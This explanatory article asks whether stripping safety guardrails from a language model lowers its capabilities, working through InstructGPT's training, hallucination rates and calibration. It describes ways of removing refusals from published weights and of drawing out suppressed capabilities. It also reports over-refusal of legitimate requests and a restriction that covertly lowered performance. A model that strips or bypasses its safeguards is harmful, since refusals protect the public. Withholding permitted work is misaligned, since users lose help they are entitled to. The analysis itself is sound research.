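# Does Removing Safety Guardrails from a Language Model Reduce Its Capabilities?

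## What guardrails are, and what removing them can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been trained further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Their developers also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon, and add filters, standing instructions and rules of use. "Guardrails" is the common name for all of these restraints. People disagree about whether removing a model's guardrails would make it worse at ordinary work. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because "removing guardrails" can mean several quite different operations, at least one of which leaves the model itself unchanged.

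### How developers build an assistant

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable each time. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or more exam questions, since both are plausible continuations.

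Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare answers and say which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the original model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), a paper on how developers restrict what models can do, that the reward model is needed because people cannot rate every answer generated during training. Developers of recent models also add reasoning training, which rewards correct results on problems that a computer can check.

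Refusal training uses the same tools. The example answers to harmful requests are refusals, and the model is rewarded for declining. This training need not be a separate stage. Siddiqui and colleagues note that most current pipelines train for helpfulness and restraint at the same time, which makes it hard to trace a loss of performance to one or the other. This mixing makes it somewhat plausible, at first, that guardrails and ability can't be separated.

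The developer then adds outer layers around the finished model. Filters screen what users send and what the model returns, and can block a message, rewrite it or route it elsewhere. A system prompt, text the developer places before every conversation, can include safety instructions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the test report that accompanies a release), Anthropic found that such instructions improved the handling of harmful requests on its own website. The outermost layer is the usage policy, a set of terms the customer agrees to.

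### Five operations

"Removing guardrails" can mean any of the first four operations below. The fifth, unlearning, comes up in the debate as a comparison.

| Operation | What goes | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting usage rules or outside filters | Contract terms, or software that screens requests and answers | Nothing |
| Training a helpful-only version | Refusal training | The developer produces a different set |
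| Removing refusals from a finished model | The trained tendency to decline | Someone alters the existing set |
| Going back to the base model | All post-training | The developer returns to an earlier set |
| Unlearning | Chosen knowledge or skills | The developer alters the existing set |

Lifting a filter can give users stronger answers without improving the model. Anthropic's flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, "are the same underlying model", according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would therefore have received stronger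 answers on topics where the safeguards no longer applied.

The boundary between filter and model is not always clear. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another restriction that Fable 5 had at first. On prompts about building highly capable AI, the system made the model less effective without telling the user, by methods that included rewriting the prompt and light additional fine-tuning. Anthropic has since modified this restriction. A guardrail of this sort lowers performance by design, so removing it should raise performance.

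A helpful-only model has had the demonstrations, human feedback and reasoning training that make an assistant useful, but not the training to refuse requests. Developers make such models mostly for their own use. Refusals make it hard to measure how much harm the underlying system could do, so Anthropic included a helpful-only version when it tested Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns.

Removing refusals from a finished model aims at much the same result, but it starts after refusal training has already changed the weights. Someone then alters the weights again, often an outsider working on a model whose developer has published them. This second change can cause incidental damage, so if the altered model scores lower than the original, the cause may be a clumsy edit. The lower score alone does not show that the model's capabilities depended on its refusals.

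Going back to the base model is far more drastic, because it removes most of what makes the system an assistant along with the refusals.

Unlike the other four, unlearning in AI safety usually adds a guardrail, by deleting dangerous knowledge. The developer changes the model's weights to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving performance on another, the retain set. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing a capability and removing it. Refusal training and RLHF mostly suppress capabilities, which stay in the weights, and a determined user can often draw them out. Unlearning is meant to remove them, although recent experiments have found traces of the deleted knowledge that can re-emerge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even a successful deletion may not last, because a model may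 rebuild a lost skill, such as chemical synthesis, from the harmless chemistry it has kept.

The difference between contract terms and weights mattered in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give up two exclusions in the company's usage policy, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Giving up the exclusions in the contract would therefore not have changed Claude's test scores. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government might want Claude without the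 contract terms, or might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the first more likely, and expected the government to argue that it was asking for the same model with the same weights. The second was also plausible, since Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report of a threat to make the company "tailor its model to the military's needs". The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The California court set aside one such designation in August, and in September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

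### What counts as capability

Capability means what a model can do, whether or not it refuses to do it, so a refusal is not evidence of inability. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Those refusals don't show that Claude lacked knowledge of disease.

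Tests measure capability only through behavior, so a change in a model's willingness to answer can look like a change in capability. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of the 100 questions on a chemistry test, but refusal training makes it decline 10 of those 80 because they mention poisons. It scores 70, and removing the refusals raises its score to 80, though it has learned no chemistry. Training a model to be helpful can cause the same confusion. OpenAI said that the human feedback training for InstructGPT, its 2022 version of GPT-3, "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. In a passage quoted by Analytics India Magazine, the company reasoned that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original text prediction training, too little to teach the model much that was new.

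There are also several things to measure. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. Human preference is how often people choose its answers over another model's. The hallucination rate is how often it makes things up, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. One of these can easily improve while another gets worse. Suppose a model answers all of 100 factual questions, claims 90% confidence each time, and gets 60 right. After further training, it says it doesn't know the answer to 30 of them and answers the other 70, claiming 80% confidence and getting 55 right. Its accuracy has dropped from 60% to 55%, but it now gives 15 false answers instead of 40. It is also better calibrated, because it claims 80% confidence and gets 79% of the questions it attempts right, compared with 90% and 60% before. Raters who check facts will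 probably prefer the new version, but raters who don't may prefer the old one because it always gave an answer.

So "the model got worse" is an incomplete statement until someone names the measure.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the performance that a model loses through alignment or safety training the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in that forum's wiki, uses the term more broadly and counts extra developer time and computing power as well. For the question of guardrails the narrow sense is the useful one, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

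$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the weights after it, and $\Phi$ for the score on a fixed set of general tests. If a model scores 70 before and 67 after, the tax is 3 points. If it scores 72 after, the tax is −2 points, which means the score rose.

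The size of the tax depends on which model counts as "before". Imagine a base model that scores 50 on a test of following instructions. Helpfulness training raises the score to 70, and refusal training then lowers it to 67. Measured from the base model, the tax is 50 − 67 = −17, a large gain. Measured from the point just before refusal training, it is 70 − 67 = 3, a small loss. Only the second figure isolates the effect of refusal training. The first includes the gain from helpfulness training, so it can mislead readers into thinking that safety training improved the model. Even careful work can mix these baselines. Sun and colleagues define "before" in their formula as a model trained only to predict text, but the models in their experiments had already learned to follow instructions.

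Researchers disagree about which part of post-training causes the loss in capability. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of it comes from the restrictions and little from teaching a model to follow people's intentions. They cite over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, as support. This is weak evidence about capability, because a model that declines a harmless request may still be able to fulfill it. If post-training lowers a model's score by 3 points, removing refusals afterward won't necessarily raise it by 3 points. The removal changes the weights again, which may have side effects, and doesn't undo the earlier training.

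### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to set out the common argument that removing guardrails makes a model worse.

1. Alignment training improved GPT-3: people preferred the answers of InstructGPT.
2. The same training roughly halved the rate at which the model invented facts.
3. Deleting capabilities from a trained model, one after another, does damage that compounds.
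4. Therefore, removing a model's guardrails will degrade it.

Each of the three premises has research behind it. The trouble lies in getting from them to the conclusion.

The premise that GPT-3 improved rests on a comparison between a model trained only to predict text and one also trained with demonstrations and human feedback. It is therefore directly relevant to going back to the base model. It applies to a helpful-only version, or to a finished model without its refusals, only if the improvement came from the restraint rather than from the instruction-following training that accompanied it.

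The argument from the halving of invented facts requires a similar assumption, that the model's greater fidelity depends on its refusals and would be lost if they were removed. The figure also comes from closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, in which the model should use only the text it is given. A model can get better at sticking to that text without becoming more reliable about the world in general.

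The premise about deletion applies to removing guardrails only if a refusal is the kind of thing unlearning deletes, which still has to be shown. Unlearning and removing refusals both alter weights, and the analogy would hold if any alteration of a finished model did compounding harm. But then all further training would be suspect, including the training that improved GPT-3. If the harm instead comes from removing knowledge that other abilities rely on, the premise carries over only if those abilities rely on refusals in the same way.

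A related argument appeared during the Pentagon dispute. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, an article for the law firm Jones Walker, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) wrote that safety training shapes how a model reasons and that removing it "produces a fundamentally different system". They mention neither InstructGPT nor unlearning, and they worry that the new system would be unpredictable in high-stakes settings. They may well be right, but that is a different concern, since a model can become less predictable without scoring any lower. However, they describe safety as part of the architecture, which suggests the evidence the original argument most needs: that refusals and abilities are so entangled in the weights that nobody can remove the refusals without harming the abilities. With that evidence, the conclusion would hardly need the history of GPT-3 or the analogy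 with unlearning.

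## What InstructGPT compared and what it found

The premise that alignment training improved GPT-3 comes from a single project, OpenAI's InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model trained on a broad sample of internet text, and InstructGPT was GPT-3 after further training with human feedback. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, January 2022) announced that InstructGPT was now the default on the company's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the full account. People clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but whether their preference bears on refusals depends on what OpenAI asked its raters to reward.

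### Three stages of training

The researchers started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, which produced the supervised (SFT) model.

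For another set of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair counts as one comparison. The reward model learned from the comparisons by minimizing this loss:

$$L = -\,\underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{mean}}\;\ln \sigma\big(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

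Here $s_{\text{preferred}}$ is the reward model's score for the answer the labeler preferred, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is its score for the other answer. The mean runs over all pairs in a ranking and then over all rankings. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so the formula treats the gap between two scores as the log odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

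If labelers prefer answer A to answer B 85% of the time, the odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. A well-trained reward model should therefore score A about 1.73 points above B, which is the natural logarithm of those odds. With that gap, each labeler who picks A adds 0.16 to the loss and each one who picks B adds 1.90, for an average of about 0.42. A reward model that scored the two answers equally would average a loss of 0.69.

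The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limited how well any model could predict their choices. The reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labelers they had learned from and about 70% of those made by other labelers.

In the last stage the model practiced on about 31,000 customer prompts for which nobody had written or ranked any answers. It produced an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers maximized the following quantity:

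$$\underset{\text{answers}}{\text{mean}}\left[s - \beta \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{SFT}}}\right] + \gamma\;\underset{\text{original text}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ln p_{\text{new}}\big]$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability given by the supervised model from which it started.

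The first bracket is the reward score minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as under the supervised model, the penalty at the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.02$ is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. That is small beside a reward gap of 1.73, but it grows as the model drifts further. The researchers included the penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a model trained too hard against it can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Human ratings were poor both when the researchers removed the penalty and when they made it 100 times stronger.

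The part weighted by $\gamma$ rewards the model for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it after early versions did worse on standard tests, and they normally use "InstructGPT" to mean the version trained with it.

Neither formula has a term for refusals, so the model could learn to refuse only from the answers the labelers wrote and the rankings they gave.

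### What the labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

The test could have been unfair to GPT-3 because customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, and the labelers had helped train the model they were judging. Ouyang and colleagues repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and also with labelers who had produced no training data, and the results hardly changed.

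These results measure preference, which is a poor guide to how much a model knows. The researchers ran eight standard tests with a few worked examples in the prompt, and the small InstructGPT scored below the full-size GPT-3 on all eight. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, it got 56% right and GPT-3 got 79%. Labelers preferred the weaker model because it did what they asked. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often and kept better to stated limits, such as a length of two paragraphs. It also made things up less often on tasks confined to a supplied text, in 21% of cases against 41% for GPT-3.

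Another comparison shows how much the preference depended on the mix of requests. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tests rewritten as instructions. The resulting models had also learned to follow instructions, but labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections consist largely of tasks a computer can grade, like classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

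### How much GPT-3 could already do

GPT-3 did badly partly because it continues text, and a bare instruction can continue in many ways. In one example the researchers picked to illustrate this, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

A better prompt can fix some of this. Two members of the team each spent an hour looking for a passage that, placed in front of a customer's request, would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used the passage that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. With it in place, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, instead of 85%. On the reward scale, 71% corresponds to a gap of about 0.90, compared with 1.73 for 85%. A couple of hours of prompt writing, with no change to the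 weights, had closed roughly half the distance. (The conversion is rough, because it treats an average over many different prompts as if it were a single pair of answers.)

So a good part of what post-training seemed to add was already in GPT-3, as OpenAI had argued from how little computing power post-training took. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 and training the largest SFT model took 4.9. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine that does a million billion calculations per second. Labor and other costs made the project more expensive than these figures imply. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, guessed that InstructGPT's full development cost was between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's.

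InstructGPT could also often follow instructions in other languages, even though about 96% of its post-training data was in English. It can hardly have learned French from so little material. Post-training apparently taught it to treat a French sentence as a request, but only imperfectly. When the researchers asked for the frog story in Swedish, the model wrote most of it in English.

Prompting may not have been able to draw out everything. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and it's unclear whether a better prompt would have closed the rest of the gap. Leike thought that most customers would probably prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computing power on each of the base model's answers. Part of the reason is that GPT-3 is less reliable. When the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it answered about half the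 time. In the sample they printed, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. Someone who went back to the base model would keep most of the system's knowledge but would have to work much harder to get it out.

### What the training cost

The same training made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests. SQuAD v2 contains questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing figures in a passage. The score for both is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. BLEU is a similar measure for translations. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-weight models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

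| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning, no pretraining data | With pretraining data mixed in (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, no examples (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2, with examples (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples (% correct) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
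| French to English, no examples (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without the pretraining data, the model lost about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation when the prompt included examples. Mixing in that data reversed most of the losses, and the final model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored below GPT-3 on translation and DROP. On DROP without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points it had lost. On SQuAD, it matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples and scored more than 4 points lower when it didn't. Some other scores rose, including on RTE, a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, where the final model got 77% right with examples, against 61% for GPT-3.

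The researchers also tried to prevent the losses by strengthening the penalty for drift. On the smallest model, they raised it to a hundred times its usual strength and measured drift from GPT-3 itself, but the scores still did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customer prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't require. Training on the original data does protect them, but not indefinitely. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long with that data mixed in, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

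OpenAI calls these losses an alignment tax and attributes them to training the model only on customer tasks. Some of the drop may also come from how the model phrases its answers. For one DROP question the expected answer is "25 to 44", and a model that put those words in a full sentence would get less than half credit despite being correct. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so phrasing can't explain the drop there. Neither cause involves refusing, so removing refusals from InstructGPT, if it refused much at all, would not have recovered the lost points.

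### Helpfulness came first

While collecting the training data, OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

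Greater safety is unlikely to be why labelers preferred InstructGPT, although the reversal could be read that way, which would help the argument about guardrails. The labelers also flagged answers that contained sexual or violent content, encouraged abuse or denigrated a protected group. Such answers were too rare for the researchers to find a significant difference between the models, and OpenAI described the rate as equally low for both. Any difference in how often the models gave such answers therefore can't explain much of the 85% preference.

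InstructGPT also rarely refused requests. Its developers allowed it to produce harmful or dishonest answers when a user asked for them, and they said its tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. In one of their examples, the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of other questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice.

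The toxicity test shows the same pattern. Each model completed 5,000 sentence openings, and an automatic detector called Perspective API rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. When instructed to be polite and respectful, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 averaged 0.233. With no instruction, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When the researchers asked for maximally biased and offensive language, GPT-3 rose to 0.285 and InstructGPT to 0.400. Human feedback had made the model more obedient, even when the instruction was to be toxic.

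InstructGPT was therefore much closer to a helpful-only model than to one with guardrails. It may have learned a little restraint, since OpenAI chose labelers who were good at spotting sensitive content and asked them to keep potential harm in mind. But comparing such a model with its base model can't isolate the effect of refusals. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were exploring refusals for later versions, and warned that a model might over-generalize and refuse harmless instructions.

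ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said in its announcement that the model could reject inappropriate requests, and that training it to be more cautious made it unwilling to answer some questions it could answer correctly. Comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT wouldn't isolate the effect of refusals, because ChatGPT came from a newer base model and was trained on new conversational data.

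The study supports the prediction that a user who went back to the base model would lose a great deal of convenience and reliability, though the model would probably score somewhat higher on a few tests, such as DROP and translation.

### Is alignment itself a capability?

Some people would object to separating alignment from capability. On a common definition, aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its programmer or user intends. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this definition to chess. Programmers want a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. By the same reasoning, InstructGPT became more capable because it became more aligned, and removing a model's alignment should make it less capable.

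*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, extends this argument to how AI companies behave, using RLHF as its main example. RLHF made models less toxic and also much more useful. The leading labs all adopted it, probably more because they could not compete without it than because they worried about dangerous AI. The essay adds that GPT-4 is both far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. A follow-up, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, compares aligned AI to solar power, which people once dismissed as a luxury but which is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions.

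In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared that score with two measures of human preference. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades to approximate human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. One explanation they discuss is that people prefer smarter answers, so training a model on human preferences amounts to training it to be smarter. They warn that a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

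The correlation is across different models, so it does not show what would happen to any one model that lost part of its training. Scale may well drive both sides of the correlation, because the preference scores track the computing power used in training just as closely (79.8% and 61.5%). Some of the best base models also beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

It is reasonable to define alignment as following the user's intent, and on that definition removing a model's alignment makes the model worse almost by definition. InstructGPT is a fair illustration. But when a model refuses a request, it does not do what its user intends. Refusal training therefore makes a model less aligned in this sense, at least with the users whose requests it declines, and removing the refusals makes it more aligned. On this definition, the negative-tax argument predicts that a model without refusals would be no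 worse, and perhaps slightly better.

A defender could reply that the developer's intent is the one that counts, which makes refusing harmful requests part of alignment. A model that stops refusing has then lost something its developer wanted, but only in that it no longer treats harmful requests differently from harmless ones. This doesn't show that it has become worse at chess, French or coding. The argument seems to show this only because it uses "alignment" to mean following instructions in the premise and refusing harmful ones in the conclusion.

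A commenter on the negative-tax essay suggested that if raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harmlessness, capabilities would probably improve, if anything. InstructGPT's training came fairly close to this, because its labelers put helpfulness first, and the model still became more useful. The essay's writers replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, well beyond whether it will use rude words. They are probably right, but they are again comparing a base model with an assistant.

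The same commenter conceded that raters who get no special instructions will probably reward decency along with helpfulness, so separating the two takes extra work. This gives the negative tax a real, if modest, meaning, because training for helpfulness may also produce some restraint with almost no extra effort. That would make a guarded assistant easy to build, but it wouldn't make the assistant's usefulness depend on its guardrails.

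Leike considered InstructGPT's tax on usability "quite significantly negative" because the model was so much easier to use than its base model. He also pointed out that the preference figures don't account for content restrictions, which may impose a separate tax when a model refuses legitimate work.

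## How training stages change hallucination and confidence

OpenAI found that InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3, but tested this only on tasks where the input contained the facts the model needed. People who expect a model to get worse without its guardrails often cite this second InstructGPT result, though the version that made up facts least often had not been through reinforcement learning. On questions about the wider world, post-training has had mixed results. It can make a model more truthful, but it can also make it more confident when it is wrong.

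### What the 21% and 41% measure

Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers flagged hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's answers on closed-domain tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's. In these tasks, the model should use only the text it is given. Adding anything from outside that text counts as a hallucination, even if it is true, but repeating an error from the text does not. Labelers marked hallucination as one of several yes-or-no items on a form.

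Only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, so the researchers pooled the results for all three model sizes. As a result, neither percentage describes any particular model. To save money, the researchers usually had a single labeler judge each comparison.

### The supervised model invented least

Since InstructGPT went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, the drop from 41% to 21% could have come from either. When OpenAI announced the model, it also published a figure for the supervised model, which had only learned to imitate people's answers. The hallucination rates were 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The last figure is lower than the 21% in the paper. The two may describe different variants, since the team trained InstructGPT both with and without its original pretraining data.)

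Training the model to imitate example answers cut the rate of made-up information by about four fifths. The model that also went through reinforcement learning made things up more than twice as often as the one with only this supervised training. It is therefore hard to credit human feedback with the improvement, if feedback means people's rankings of answers. OpenAI's labelers did contribute to it by writing good example answers.

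The comparison is not a perfect before and after, because Ouyang and colleagues' supervised baseline went through the example answers 16 times, whereas the reinforcement learning started from a version that had gone through them twice. Length may also have affected the result, since a shorter reply has fewer chances to include something false. The example answers were short, and in a separate test of toxicity the researchers suspected that the supervised model was giving very short replies.

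Labelers preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, even though InstructGPT invented more. This preference makes sense because the labelers had put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked answers for training, and a fuller answer with one invented detail can easily seem more helpful than a bare one.

Refusals can hardly explain any of this, since InstructGPT rarely refused anything, and OpenAI still described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

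### Truthfulness about the world

For questions without a supplied text, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to elicit popular myths, such as whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the more useful score is the share of answers that are both. With a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, the 175-billion-weight models received the following scores from an automatic grader.

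| Model | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% |
| Supervised model | 27.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, no pretraining data | 75.2% |
| With pretraining data mixed in (InstructGPT) | 68.9% |

Here nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than supervised training, the reverse of the pattern on closed-domain tasks. The size of the gain depends on the prompt and the grader. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement in human ratings small but significant, though elsewhere they say InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Some of the questions were chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which biased the comparison against it, but InstructGPT kept most of its lead on the rest.

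The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The pretraining data mixed into its training may be the reason. On the automatic measure of truthfulness alone, the small GPT-3 scored 31%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 55%, but the version with pretraining data mixed in scored only 30%. That data is a broad sample of the internet, which is where a model would pick up the myths. The mixture seems to have hurt the larger models less.

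Another version of the test added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The full-size supervised model was then truthful 85% of the time, mostly because it declined to answer, and was both truthful and informative only 21% of the time.

A model abstains when it declines because it doesn't know the answer, and refuses when it declines because the answer could do harm. Only refusing is a safety guardrail, but researchers sometimes use "refusal" for both, and the two can look alike from the outside. Abstaining reduces the number of false answers, whereas refusing to help with a robbery doesn't make a model more accurate about history.

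### How training can teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a 2023 talk that training a model to imitate human-written answers can teach it to make things up. Suppose a labeler knows who wrote an obscure novel and writes the name as the example answer. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, it learns to retrieve it. If it didn't, it learns to give a confident name without having the fact, and it can carry that habit over to questions about other novels. Labelers can't avoid this because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

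Schulman's explanation is compatible with OpenAI's figures, in which the supervised model hallucinated least, because those figures come from closed-domain tasks. In these tasks the labeler and the model read the same text, and neither needs outside knowledge, so imitation should teach honesty if the labelers were careful. Imitation should cause hallucination mainly on questions about the world, and supervised training brought almost no improvement on TruthfulQA, which asks such questions. This result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because TruthfulQA mostly tests myths rather than gaps in a model's knowledge.

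The researchers also accepted worse probabilities during supervised training in exchange for answers that people preferred. The models began to overfit after one pass through the example answers: they kept getting better at predicting those answers but got worse at predicting similar ones they hadn't seen. The researchers trained them for 16 passes anyway, because this improved their reward model scores and human ratings.

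Benchmark scoring can also reward guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, relay Kalai and colleagues' (2025) argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 20% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions will score about 20 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

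The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to make a confident error cost more than an admission of ignorance. If each wrong answer loses $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess is worth on average

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%. At the usual penalty of zero, any chance at all makes guessing worthwhile.

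Human raters can also make a model less confident, sometimes too much so. OpenAI told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Yet it accepted the premise of a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories that it attributed to experts. Few of the training prompts had contained false premises, so the model had little training in rejecting them.

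### Measuring confidence

Researchers usually gauge calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, counting fuller bins more heavily:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

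$n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose one bin holds 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 70%, and the other holds 400 with an average confidence of 45% and an accuracy of 40%. The gaps are 25 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. A model that is right half the time and whose confidence is always 50% has an ECE of zero.

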